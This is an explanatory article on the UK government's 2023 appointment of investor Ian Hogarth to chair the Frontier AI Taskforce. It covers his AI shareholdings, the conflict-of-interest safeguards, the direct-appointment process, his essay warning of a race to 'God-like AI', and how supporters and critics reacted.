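# The appointment of Ian Hogarth to chair the UK Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023

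## The taskforce, its chair and the rules on private interests

In June 2023 the UK government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as the unpaid chair of a new body for research on advanced artificial intelligence. The body was first called the Foundation Model Taskforce, became better known as the Frontier AI Taskforce, and is now the AI Security Institute. Hogarth had invested in dozens of AI companies, including Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Two months before his appointment, he had warned in the *Financial Times* against a race toward "God-like AI", his phrase for AI far more capable than people and able to learn and develop without supervision. Supporters thought he knew the field and took its dangers seriously. Critics worried about his shares in AI companies, and some worried more about his warning against the race.

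### The taskforce and its names

The government announced the taskforce in April 2023 with initial funding of £100 million. Its subject was foundation models, which are AI systems that are trained on massive data sets and can be applied to many tasks. The language models behind ChatGPT are an example. The taskforce sat in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then a few months old, but its chair reported directly to the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and the Technology Secretary. Ministers modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, the unit under the venture capitalist Kate Bingham that bought Covid-19 vaccines for the UK in 2020. In the press release that named Hogarth, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the government promised the new body the same "agility and delegated authority", so that the chair could take decisions "at pace".

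In that release, ministers asked the taskforce to carry out safety research in the run-up to the first global summit on AI safety, which the UK hosted that November, and to build up the country's own capabilities in foundation models. AI companies had promised it early or priority access to their models, but the promise was voluntary, so the taskforce needed the goodwill of the companies whose products it meant to test. The position has not changed much since. The New York Times reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the institute has no regulatory power and that its researchers do not learn how companies train their leading models.

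The same newspaper traced the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street where, by Sunak's account, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told him that the pace of development surprised even them. The meeting took place in late May, a month after the government had committed the £100 million, so it cannot explain why the taskforce was created, though it may help to explain what the taskforce became.

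The taskforce's name changed three times in under two years. On 7 September 2023 the Foundation Model Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce. "Frontier AI" is the usual term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In November 2023 Sunak announced at the Bletchley Park summit that the taskforce would become a standing AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, Technology Secretary in the new Labour government, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. City AM's *AI Security Institute chair moves investment firm away from UK* attributes the change to a more pro-growth approach to AI regulation.

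By 2026 the institute had about 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. In July 2026 the next Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, closed DSIT, shared out its functions and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office (UK government, *Machinery of Government changes*). He also created an "AI Taskforce" to run the government's overall AI strategy, which Patrick Vallance would chair (Civil Service World, *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce*, 2026). Despite its name, this is a different body from Hogarth's taskforce.

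### Hogarth and his terms of office

Hogarth studied information engineering at Cambridge and specialised in machine learning for his master's degree, according to Wikipedia's *Ian Hogarth*. In 2007 he and two friends, Michelle You and Pete Smith, founded Songkick, a live-music start-up, which he ran as chief executive until it had 12 million monthly users. Since 2018 he has co-written the *State of AI* report, an annual survey of progress in AI, and he is a visiting professor at University College London. Slush's *Ian Hogarth*, a speaker's biography, describes him as a "prolific angel investor" with stakes in more than 50 AI companies. In 2021 he co-founded the venture capital firm Plural with Taavet Hinrikus, a co-founder of the payments company Wise. Plural backs young European companies, only some of which work on AI. Hogarth led its investment in Proxima Fusion, for example, which is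 developing fusion power plants.

Hogarth kept his role at Plural and his chairmanship of Phasecraft, a quantum software company, when he joined the government. DSIT's register of his interests on GOV.UK, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, stated that he would "continue his normal business activities" while chair. At least towards the end, the job took ten days a year, according to *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, a written parliamentary answer by the DSIT minister Ian Murray (2025). Murray also classed it as a direct ministerial appointment, which a minister makes by personal choice, outside the regulated system of open competition for public appointments.

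DSIT's register divides his time in office into three terms:

| Term | Dates | Body he chaired |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 June 2023 to 11 December 2024 | The taskforce, then the AI Safety Institute |
| Second | 12 December 2024 to 9 February 2025 | The AI Safety Institute |
| Third | 10 February to 9 December 2025 | The AI Security Institute |

Some of the dates differ slightly. Elsewhere in the register, DSIT gives his appointment date as 14 June 2023, but the government announced it on 18 June. The third term begins four days before Kyle announced the institute's new name.

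The public record conflicts on who chairs the institute now. On 18 December 2025, nine days after Hogarth's third term ran out, Murray listed his post among "Appointments that have now ended". Yet in May 2026 The New York Times interviewed Hogarth and described him as "now chair of the institute", and in June the AI Security Institute's website still presented him as "Our Chair". The website is weak evidence because it can be out of date. Its page for de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 30 November 2026, had a footer that still placed the institute within DSIT, four months after the move to the Cabinet Office. The interview is harder to dismiss. DSIT may have reappointed him after Murray's answer, although his earlier terms had followed one another without a gap, or he may have carried on without a formal term.

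Later announcements leave it unclear whether Hogarth is still chair in December 2026. In August the institute gained a new director, Henry de Zoete, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported. In September the government made Jade Leung, until then the institute's chief technology officer, vice-chair. Having a vice-chair suggests that there is a chair, but the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) does not name one. The government appears to have announced neither a reappointment nor a successor. Hogarth was probably still chair in the middle of 2026, though it is unclear on what terms.

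### What an investor owns

Whether Hogarth's investments mattered depends partly on how people in his trade make money, and they do so in more than one way.

An angel investor uses personal money to buy shares in a very young company. The sum and the stake are often small, but the stake can become valuable. Suppose an angel pays £25,000 for 1 per cent of a start-up. Later investors put in more money and receive new shares, which cuts the angel's stake to 0.5 per cent. If the company is by then worth £1 billion, the angel's shares are worth £5 million. Until the company lists on a stock exchange or another firm buys it, the shares are hard to sell, because private companies' shares have no open market and the company's own rules often restrict who may buy them.

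A venture capitalist mostly invests other people's money. Pension funds, universities and rich individuals commit capital to a fund, and the partners of the venture firm choose which companies to invest in. The firm charges its investors an annual fee, commonly around 2 per cent of the fund, which pays salaries and other costs. The partners can earn more from carried interest, a share of the fund's profit, commonly 20 per cent, that they receive once the investors have their capital back. If a £100 million fund returns £300 million, the profit is £200 million and the partners' 20 per cent share is £40 million.

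So a partner may own no shares in a company and still grow richer when its value rises. A partner also cannot easily get rid of that interest, because the fund owns the company's shares, one partner cannot sell them alone, and carried interest usually depends on how the whole portfolio does. Partners often also invest some of their own money in the fund, and they may own part of the firm that manages it. City AM found that Hogarth and Hinrikus had each controlled 20 per cent of Plural's UK management company before the firm moved its headquarters to Estonia. Finally, any wealthy person can be a passive investor in somebody else's fund, with no say over what it buys and sometimes little knowledge of it.

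### Conflicts of interest and the usual remedies

A conflict of interest is a private interest that could affect how someone carries out a public duty, or that others could reasonably believe affects it. Because a conflict is a situation rather than an act, a chair who behaves impeccably can still have one.

DSIT undertook to deal with any "actual, potential or perceived" conflict of Hogarth's. The press release and the register both use this phrase without defining it. In the ordinary sense, a conflict is actual if the chair owns shares in a company that is bidding for a contract the chair will award. It is potential if the chair owns shares in a company that has no dealings with the taskforce yet but may well have some next year. The taskforce was new and its remit was still changing, so such conflicts could arise, and the government promised "regular checks and controls" for this reason.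 A conflict can be perceived even if the chair no longer has a stake, because a reasonable outsider might still wonder whether a chair who sold the shares last month favours the company.

Perceived conflicts of interest are the most contentious of the three kinds, because a broad reading would exclude nearly everyone who understands frontier AI. The institute's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Leung used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Anyone who wants technical knowledge inside government has to accept some past ties to the industry. How many to accept, and whether owning part of a company is worse than having worked for one, are matters of judgement.

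Public bodies normally have three remedies for conflicts of interest. The first is disclosure, which means declaring the interest to the employer or to the public. DSIT's appointees come under the Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies, which requires them to declare their own relevant interests and those of close family members. Hogarth's entry in DSIT's register therefore covers his wife, who runs a carbon-removal start-up. Disclosure leaves the interest in place but lets other people judge it and watch for its effects. How much it achieves depends on who sees the declaration and when.

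Recusal means standing aside from a decision because of a private interest in it. It suits individual decisions, such as awarding a contract or a grant, but suits a chair's broader work less well, because a chair also decides what the organisation pays attention to and cannot stand aside from that. This limit has recently come up in Parliament over Matt Clifford, who chairs the public research-funding agency ARIA. He accepted a lobbying job at Anthropic in 2026 and meant to keep both posts. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked whether the government would ever find a conflict "too significant to be managed through recusal". The question also applies to Hogarth, although his ties were shareholdings rather than a current job.

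Divestment means disposing of a shareholding so that its owner no longer gains or loses by it. It is the strongest remedy for financial conflicts of interest, but it takes time when the shares have no open market, and the price and date of the sale determine whether the owner has already profited from holding office. It also works much better for an angel investor's own shares than for carried interest. None of the three remedies addresses the risk that a working investor will use knowledge gained in government, such as which models are dangerous or which rules are coming, for private gain, so agreements of this kind usually add a duty of confidence.

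In Hogarth's case DSIT combined all of these. He agreed the terms with Sarah Munby, who in 2023 was the department's Permanent Secretary, its most senior civil servant. Both signed a mitigation agreement, which DSIT has summarised but never published.

### Two senses of capture

Critics of the appointment also spoke of capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees. This is a charge against an institution more than against a person. In one sense, capture works through money and careers, when officials go easy on companies because they own shares in them, hope to work for them or need their cooperation. In the other sense, it works through shared assumptions. Officials who trained in the same laboratories and move in the same circles as the people they oversee may come to see the problem as the industry does, in good faith and without any payment.

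Shareholdings and job moves leave records, but shared assumptions have to be inferred from what a body chose to study and what it passed over. That inference is unreliable, since officials may agree with the industry simply because it is right. Recusal and divestment deal with money, but selling shares does not change a chair's convictions.

The taskforce was not a regulator and had no rules to relax, so neither sense of capture fits it easily. Capture by companies would show in which risks it prioritised, how hard it tested their models and what it published, but outsiders can check only part of this. The New York Times reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, which does not look like leniency. The paper also reported that the institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies.

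## How Hogarth was chosen

Hogarth published an essay in the *Financial Times* in mid-April 2023, shortly before the government announced the taskforce. It is the fullest statement of what he believed when ministers picked him, and he also disclosed some of his investments in it.

### The essay

In *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, Hogarth (2023) described a dinner party that February at an AI researcher's flat in London. He asked one of the guests how far away artificial general intelligence (AGI) was. He explained that the term usually refers to a computer system that can produce new scientific knowledge and do any task a person can. The guest said it was possible "from now onwards", though Hogarth noted that other estimates ranged from a decade to half a century or more. Hogarth then asked whether the guest should be warning people. The guest seemed to him to feel the responsibility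 but to be going along with the pace of the field. At home, Hogarth thought about the world his four-year-old would grow up in. He became angry that a few private companies were making decisions that might affect every life on Earth, with no democratic oversight, and he included himself in the community responsible.

Hogarth wrote "God-like AI" because he thought "AGI" too bland a name for what was at stake, though he did not think anyone had built such a system yet. His term also implies more than "AGI" does, because a machine that matches people at every task is not necessarily beyond their control. Hogarth recognised this difference, writing that much of the disagreement over regulation comes down to how soon AGI will arrive and whether it will then be God-like or merely "human level". His case for drastic measures depends on at least a fair chance that it will be God-like. He supported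 that mainly by pointing to the speed of recent progress and the possibility that an AI might one day improve itself without human help.

The essay's main argument is about competition, and it starts from computing power. Developers had increased the computing power used to train AI models 100-million-fold in ten years, and increases tended to bring sudden jumps in ability. OpenAI's models, for example, rose from the bottom tenth of bar exam results with GPT-3.5 to the top tenth with GPT-4. Hogarth wrote that developers "grow" such systems rather than program them, so they cannot show in advance what a new one will do. He contrasted this with the first nuclear test in 1945, before which physicists had shown that the bomb was almost certain not to set fire to the atmosphere.

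For the 2021 *State of AI* report, Hogarth and his co-author Nathan Benaich counted fewer than 100 people at the main laboratories who worked on alignment, the effort to give AI systems goals that match human values. These researchers made up about 2 per cent of the staff at DeepMind and 7 per cent at OpenAI. Meanwhile, investment in AGI start-ups grew from $23 million in 2012, all of it for DeepMind, to $20 billion for at least eight organisations in 2023.

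The headcounts were two years old by then, and they may have missed people who worked on safety under another name. Anthropic was better evidence for his argument. By his figures, 42 per cent of its team worked on alignment in 2021, yet he wrote that it was "locked in the same race". If a laboratory that puts so much into safety still has to keep pace with its rivals, more careful management at any one company will not solve the problem. Hogarth concluded that governments had to step in, and he believed that many people in the laboratories would welcome it.

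Researchers in America and Europe had often raised with Hogarth the objection that China might build AGI first if they did not stay ahead. He thought this unlikely, because he believed the Chinese Communist Party would not let a company build something more powerful than the Party's leader, and because sanctions were keeping the most advanced chips out of China. Both points were political judgements, and the second depended on the sanctions holding.

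Hogarth kept making the argument in office. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records that he again described a race between companies and countries when he spoke to a House of Lords inquiry in September 2023. He also said that the computing power behind leading models might grow by another factor of a million within a decade.

In the essay, Hogarth proposed remedies modelled on biology. Regulators could treat narrowly useful AI like new drugs, which have to pass clinical trials, and attempts at God-like AI like experiments that make viruses more dangerous, which governments control strictly and have at times halted. In a thought experiment he called "The Island", experts would work on God-like AI only inside a highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks, and could sell a system only after proving it safe. All other attempts would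 be illegal. His precedent for taking the profit motive out of dangerous research was Cern, the intergovernmental particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

He had also suggested that, more immediately, governments could take control of access to the most advanced chips in 2023 and question the heads of the laboratories under oath about their timelines and the security problems they had found. He had signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on developing systems more powerful than GPT-4.

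The essay's proposals did not include a government research unit. Its most relevant passage is a complaint that only private companies had access to the unmodified versions of the leading models, without oversight from governments or academics. A public body with its own researchers and access to the models would partly address that complaint, although it would not directly slow the race.

Hogarth disclosed some details of his AI investments. He wrote that he had backed more than 50 AI start-ups in Europe and the US since 2014, and named two of them, Anthropic and the defence company Helsing. He called himself a "small shareholder" in Anthropic but gave no figure for either stake. He said he would keep investing in start-ups that worked on safety or on narrowly useful AI, but could no longer invest in companies that added to the AI race. He did not say he would sell his existing Anthropic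 shares, though he supported a plan to turn companies like Anthropic into a Cern-like organisation, which would probably have made the shares worth less. Tech Monitor later attributed the 50 investments to Plural, but by Hogarth's account they began seven years before the firm existed, so at least some were his personally.

### From the essay to the appointment

Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) recommended Hogarth's essay on 14 April. A user of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people worried about AI risk, posted its closing paragraphs under the title *FT We must slow down the race to God-like AI* and praised it for getting a lot right. On 21 May Hogarth made the same case in an interview, Novara Media's *God-Like AI Is Closer Than You Think* (2023), whose introduction gave his view that political elites had so far ignored the danger.

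By then government policy was moving towards Hogarth's views. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study of British AI policy from the research organisation GovAI, describes the strategy until that spring as "pro-innovation", with existing regulators taking a light-touch approach. The taskforce's first brief reflected that strategy. The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells compared it with the new brief in *What's the rush*, a blog post from the day after Hogarth's appointment. In April ministers had wanted the taskforce to build "sovereign" capabilities, spend its money on infrastructure and on AI for public services, and launch its first pilots within six months. Safety came last on the list. By 18 June safety research was a key focus for the coming months, and Sanchez-Graells wondered whether £100 million could pay for both that and the original aims.

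Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, helped to design the taskforce in the spring of 2023 and was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies, according to TIME's profile *Matt Clifford*. He later represented the Prime Minister in preparing the summit, and the UK government made him vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board.

Sunak met the heads of the three AI companies at Downing Street on 24 May. The UK government's statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed and says the three men agreed to work closely with the taskforce. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a fuller account, drawn partly from two people with knowledge of the meeting. After polite talk about the economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the risks. He asked why they had signed a declaration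 that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to a summit in the autumn and got each of them to agree that the taskforce could test new models before release.

The dates in this account are not quite consistent. The declaration, a one-sentence statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, came out on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have known of it in advance, or TIME's informants, recalling events more than a year later, may have confused two conversations. Either way, Sunak had taken up the subject of Hogarth's essay at least three weeks before the government announced Hogarth's appointment.

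On 7 June, as Sunak visited Washington, the government announced the summit. Policymakers were then "in a state of panic" over the extinction warning, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). On 12 June, Sunak told a technology conference in London that leading on AI also meant leading on AI safety, and he disclosed the companies' promise of "early or priority access". Officials and the companies had agreed on that wording but not on what it meant. TIME reported that nobody yet knew whether the government would receive the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or only a link for sending the models questions.

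The government announced Hogarth's appointment on Sunday 18 June. In its press release, it cited the *State of AI* report, his university post, the companies he had founded and his "connections across the AI sector", but did not mention the essay. In his own statement, Hogarth repeated his argument that safety research had too few resources while AI's capabilities grew, which was the part ministers could most easily share, and left out the race between companies. Sunak and Chloe Smith, then Technology Secretary, spoke of growth as well as safety. In TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023), a profile from that September, Hogarth said he worked without pay because he saw the job as a "critical public service".

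It is unclear who first suggested Hogarth. According to the BBC's *Can the UK be an AI superpower?*, the Prime Minister, to whom the chair would report, asked him to take the job, but Sunak may well have acted on somebody's advice. Neither the press release nor TIME's profile names an adviser who put Hogarth forward or a rival candidate, or gives a date when he was approached. Neither TIME nor City AM shows that the essay led to the appointment, though both mention it just before they mention the appointment. Clifford knew the industry and was helping to design the body, so he may have recommended Hogarth, but this is a guess, and others in Downing Street may have been just as well placed to do so.

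Sanchez-Graells had not looked into Hogarth's suitability and did not dispute it. He asked what process ministers had used to select the chair, "if there was one", and why they had announced the appointment on a Sunday. The government does not appear to have answered. Sanchez-Graells was more shocked by the recruitment that followed. On the day of the announcement, Hogarth used Twitter to invite AI specialists to join him and directed them to a Google form.

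Hogarth's term had already begun by then, whichever of the two start dates in DSIT's register is correct. The earlier date, 12 June, was also the day of Sunak's conference speech, which may be a coincidence. The delay before the announcement was short, but ministers had promised that the safeguards on his private interests would take effect "from the start of his role", and DSIT's register does not make clear when that was.

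### What a direct ministerial appointment allows

Ministers can simply choose someone for a direct ministerial appointment, but they have much less freedom over most other posts. Civil Service jobs must by law be filled on merit after a fair and open competition, though ministers may take some part in the process. The Civil Service Commission reminded the incoming Labour ministers of these rules in *Ministerial involvement in Civil Service recruitment* (2024). For regulated public appointments, which include the chairs of many public bodies, the minister makes the final choice but has to follow a Governance Code. The Code normally calls for an advertisement and a panel that assesses the candidates, and an independent commissioner checks that departments comply.

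Some general law still applies. The UK government's *Updated Desk Note on Direct Ministerial Appointments*, an internal guide, told officials that such a choice must be rational, procedurally fair and non-discriminatory. It must also comply with the public sector equality duty, which obliges public authorities to consider how their decisions affect people of different races, sexes and other protected groups. These rules matter mainly if someone later challenges the appointment in court. They do not in themselves oblige a minister to advertise the post or interview a second candidate.

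*Direct Ministerial Appointments*, the Cabinet Office's current official page, defines these posts as short-term and advisory. Hogarth's post fitted that description loosely, since his three terms added up to two and a half years and ministers had promised the chair authority to make decisions, not just to advise. However, his last term committed him to ten days a year, which would have left him little time to run anything.

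Which rules DSIT followed in June 2023 is hard to establish. The UK government's *Direct appointments* (2022), a short public paper, already distinguished direct appointments from public ones and set out rules for the people appointed. The surviving desk note dates from 27 June 2024, a year after Hogarth started, according to an MP's question to the Cabinet Office minister Nick Thomas-Symonds (2026), in *Public Appointments*. The note's title suggests that it replaced an earlier version. The label "direct ministerial appointment" is also partly an inference for 2023, because Murray applied it to the term that began in February 2025 and left Hogarth out of his separate list of appointments from before July 2024. The inference rests on the post being essentially the same one and on the lack of any sign of a competition for it in 2023.

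The government first published its guidance to departments on the process on 30 October 2025, according to Thomas-Symonds (2025), in *Ministers*. MPs were pressing it at the time about a different appointment, that of Lord Mandelson as ambassador to Washington. In November the Cabinet Secretary, Chris Wormald (2025), sent the old version to the Foreign Affairs Committee in *Correspondence from the Cabinet Secretary following up on the oral evidence session*. In a second parliamentary answer, also titled *Ministers*, Thomas-Symonds (2025) said that departments were expected to do more under the new guidance on due diligence, conflicts of interest and transparency. The current version is the UK government's *Guidance on Making Direct Ministerial Appointments* (2026), from June.

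A public portal followed in December 2025. The government whip Baroness Anderson (2026) explained in *Public Appointments* that it brings together announcements of direct appointments from across government, that departments should also add existing appointments, and that appointing ministers are responsible for the accuracy of the entries. There is still no equivalent of the independent commissioner for direct appointments.

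Ministers have been reluctant to promise more. When an MP asked whether the government would ensure that direct appointees publish their interests, Thomas-Symonds (2025), in *Public Appointments*, replied that publishing details was a matter for each department. When asked whether select committees could take oral evidence from these appointees as a matter of policy, Thomas-Symonds (2026), in *Ministers*, referred the questioner to the guidance. Hogarth did appear before a parliamentary committee three months after he started.

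These changes came too late to affect how ministers chose him, since the guidance appeared less than six weeks before his third term ended, but they would matter for any later term. If the government has reappointed him since December 2025, the public should be able to find out on the portal.

### The precedent of Kate Bingham

In May 2020 Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, made Kate Bingham chair of the Vaccine Taskforce, also without a competition. She was a managing partner at SV Health Investors, a firm that invests in biotechnology. Like Hogarth, she took no pay, reported directly to the Prime Minister and came from the industry the taskforce would have to deal with. Under her the taskforce secured large supplies of vaccine early, and its success made the model attractive.

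The case for a quick appointment was stronger in 2020, when Bingham took on a job of about six months in an emergency and a delay of weeks could lead to more deaths. Hogarth's deadline was a summit whose date the government had chosen. Sanchez-Graells called that deadline "entirely arbitrary" and asked whether ministers were taking the comparison with vaccines too far. Ministers could have replied that AI was advancing quickly with or without a summit, and that the taskforce could do little until it had someone to recruit its researchers.

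Official criticism of pandemic appointments and contracts fell mostly on other people. In a November 2020 report on pandemic procurement, the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, found that departments had sometimes kept too little documentation of key decisions or of how they dealt with conflicts of interest. The report covered supplier contracts, not public appointments.

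In February 2022 the High Court ruled that Matt Hancock, as Health Secretary, had not complied with the public sector equality duty when he chose Dido Harding as interim chair of the National Institute for Health Protection and Mike Coupe as director of testing at NHS Test and Trace. The government lost because it could not show that Hancock had considered the duty before he made the appointments. The ruling did not cover Bingham's appointment, and the judges did not hold that ministers must always run an open competition. A minister who appoints someone directly therefore needs a record of how they made the decision, and DSIT does not appear to have published one for Hogarth.

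### The Sovereign AI Fund

Three years after Hogarth's appointment, DSIT used a very different process to fill another senior AI post, managing partner of the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests public money in AI. The DSIT minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) said in *Sovereign AI Fund* that the managing partner was chosen through a three-month competition with five stages and over 60 candidates. An MP had asked whether personal or political connections might influence the choice. Narayan replied that ministers had taken no part in the recruitment and had no say over the result.

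The managing partner is a civil servant and chairs a committee that can invest in individual companies up to a set limit, so the law required an open competition. DSIT still made direct appointments, including one for the same programme. Murray's list from December 2025 includes the venture capitalist James Wise as "Sovereign AI Champion" for ten days a year, the same commitment as Hogarth's. Five other people on the list held current AI roles by direct appointment, among them Clifford and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. DSIT seems to have held competitions for people who join its staff and let ministers choose the outsiders who lend it their time and reputation.

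The competition did not eliminate private interests either. According to Narayan, the managing partner stands aside from decisions that involve personal or financial interests, under terms agreed with DSIT's Permanent Secretary. Hogarth had also agreed terms in 2023. A competition does allow comparison with other candidates, and it offers some protection against the suspicion that the winner was chosen for knowing the right people.

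If DSIT had begun a three-month competition when it announced the taskforce in late April 2023, it would have had a chair by late July, about five weeks later than it did but still three months before the summit. But in April ministers were still describing the taskforce as a body for sovereign capabilities and better public services, and a panel choosing someone to run such a body might not have picked Hogarth.

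## How supporters and critics read the choice

In June 2023, Tech Monitor's report on the appointment described Hogarth as a long-time investor in AI and a critic of the speed of its development. Supporters and critics of the choice drew different conclusions from these two facts.

### The case for an insider

The UK government argued in its press release that Hogarth's commercial experience and contacts across the sector would give him "valuable insights", and Sunak promised that the taskforce would "do things differently". Ministers say similar things about most appointees. Speed was a stronger argument than the one they gave, because the taskforce had less than five months before the summit to turn the companies' vague promise of access into working arrangements. A chair with contacts inside the companies might settle in a few calls what an official would need weeks to negotiate. But investors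 make many of their contacts by investing, so a minister who looks for such contacts will tend to find people with conflicts of interest.

Others also wanted the taskforce to work outside the usual channels. On 13 June, five days before the announcement, the Tony Blair Institute, the former Prime Minister's think tank, recommended that the taskforce report directly to the Prime Minister. It also wanted ministers to dissolve the AI Council, a committee of outside experts that advised them. Both proposals concerned structure and did not depend on who chaired the taskforce.

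Not everyone found the comparison with Kate Bingham's Vaccine Taskforce convincing. In October 2023, Heale, a journalist at *The Spectator*, reported that James Phillips, a contributor to the magazine, thought the AI taskforce had a much trickier challenge. One difference is that Bingham's team could count the doses it had secured, while there was no agreed measure of whether an AI model was safe.

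Hogarth himself made a different case to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September 2023. It was about state capacity, the government's ability to do a job with its own people. When he arrived at DSIT, he said, it had "one lone researcher" with a background in machine learning, who had dropped out of a PhD to advise the Technology Secretary. Over the previous decade, many of the best academics had left for private companies, where they could get far more money and computing power. Those companies now judged the safety of their own products. Hogarth thought OpenAI had made an honest effort when it published its safety tests of GPT-4, but he did not want the country to rely on companies "marking their own homework".

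Hogarth contrasted AI with fertility treatment. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978, and Parliament passed a law on the subject in 1990. He argued that Britain managed this well because its universities and public bodies already had people who understood the science. In AI, the government would first have to recruit such people, and private employers were offering some of them ten times what it could pay. A chair whom researchers knew and respected might persuade a few to come anyway.

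By the date of the hearing, the taskforce had ten people with experience in frontier AI. Its first progress report, quoted by Computer Weekly, said they had more than 50 years of collective experience, a tenfold increase in 11 weeks. The recruits had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and three AI safety organisations: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human Compatible AI.

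These numbers come from the taskforce and are less impressive than they sound. Fifty years among ten people is an average of five each, and a tenfold rise is easy when starting from almost nothing. Still, 11 weeks is very quick for a government department to hire ten specialists. It is harder to tell how much of this was due to Hogarth, since the £100 million in funding, the Prime Minister's backing and the summit could also have attracted the recruits.

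Two other witnesses at the hearing broadly agreed with Hogarth about state capacity. Jean Innes, the incoming chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, told peers that most of the leading work was now done in company laboratories, so the government could not carry on as before. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who had sat on the AI Council and worked on machine learning at Amazon, supported the approach but said that a central group of specialists takes in new expertise quickly and struggles to spread it through the rest of the organisation. He also wondered why a body so concerned with security was not in the Ministry of Defence.

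Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, made the most detailed version of the argument. In *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?*, Clark (2023) called Hogarth a "savvy technologist" and treated technical skill as a defence against capture. He warned that companies would certainly lobby the taskforce, and that officials who could not test a model themselves would end up believing the industry's own experts. He proposed a staff of about 15 to 20 people, most of them engineers and researchers, who could run the companies' models and check the companies' claims.

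Clark's list of staff also included a "charismatic leader" who would win access to models, maintain relations with ministers and laboratories, and hire well. Hogarth fitted this description, except that Clark wanted someone full-time and Hogarth told the Lords he was doing the work alongside his day job.

Clark thought the danger was a government with too few people who understood the technology, while many critics worried about where such people came from.

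### The welcome from people worried about extinction

News of the appointment reached the Effective Altruism Forum on the morning of the announcement. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, and many of its members regard human extinction caused by AI as one of the world's most pressing problems. In *UK Foundation Model Task Force*, a user called ojorgensen (2023) passed on Hogarth's call for recruits and noted that he "seems to take X-risks from AI seriously", meaning existential risks, or threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The post had a score of 111 votes, and its author said they had no connection with Hogarth or the taskforce.

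Another user listed some of the questions on the application form, which asked what technical projects the government most needed to complete within a few months to advance AI safety, and what part the applicant would like to play in them. That afternoon Matt Clifford, who had helped to design the taskforce, commented with a new link to the form. He evidently thought the forum was a good place to find staff, or was at least reading it.

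When ojorgensen posted the same notice on LessWrong, a related forum with a stronger focus on AI and reasoning, one reader hoped that qualified users would join and get a major government interested in existential risk. Another, Vaniver, replied that the British government was already interested and that the important question was whether it would help or do harm. Vaniver thought it was more likely to help if more LessWrong users worked there.

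In another LessWrong discussion, Hauke Hillebrandt gave fuller reasons for trusting the new chair. Hillebrandt conceded that the government's first announcement had looked like "AI safety washing", a plan to build AI with some talk of safety attached, but was reassured by Hogarth's essay, his signature on the pause letter and the safety research, including LessWrong posts, that he had cited in the *State of AI* report. Hillebrandt added that misplaced trust would do little harm, because the taskforce's whole budget was about half a per cent of what investors had put into companies pursuing AGI that year. Even if the government spent it all on building more powerful models, it could hardly speed up the race.

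That second argument is only about money. Even on a small budget, a taskforce that reassured the public without making anything safer could do harm, for example by weakening support for stricter rules. Other people in the discussion, who shared Hogarth's fears, also doubted that a worried leader would make an organisation cautious. They pointed to OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, had shown that he was aware of the same dangers. This was one of the better objections to reading much into Hogarth's appointment.

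Conjecture, an AI safety company, hoped the taskforce would do more than research. Its *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce*, published on 21 July 2023, called Hogarth's essay "excellent" and asked the taskforce to promote an international laboratory along the lines of his "Island". It also proposed two limits on the computing power used to train a model. Above the lower limit, developers would have to accept close monitoring and regular audits. Above the higher one, training would be illegal unless the developer could show convincingly that it could predict and control the result. Other regulators would deal with all smaller models.

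Conjecture did not think that testing finished models would be enough. Tests can miss dangerous abilities, and a company barred from releasing a model can still use it internally or have it stolen. Conjecture therefore wanted the taskforce to be able to stop training runs, a power ministers had not given Hogarth. People who welcomed him because he had called for drastic measures were counting on him to persuade the government to go further than it had promised.

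### The welcome from industry

UKTN's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair AI taskforce* reported that the technology industry reacted well to the appointment. James Clough, a co-founder of the London start-up Robin AI, called Hogarth a "great choice for chair" who deeply understood the technology. Clough said Hogarth's work as a founder and investor had shown that he could build organisations and spot talent, which was just what the taskforce needed.

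Ed Stacey of the venture capital firm IQ Capital was only "cautiously supportive". He feared that the taskforce might adopt an opaque approval system like the one for medicines, which would slow innovation, and he wanted it to start by developing ways to measure how safely models perform. His concern had some basis, since Hogarth had made the comparison with drug trials in his essay. As an investor, Hogarth might favour the industry, but he had publicly proposed rules that many of his fellow investors would hate, so they could also lose from his appointment.

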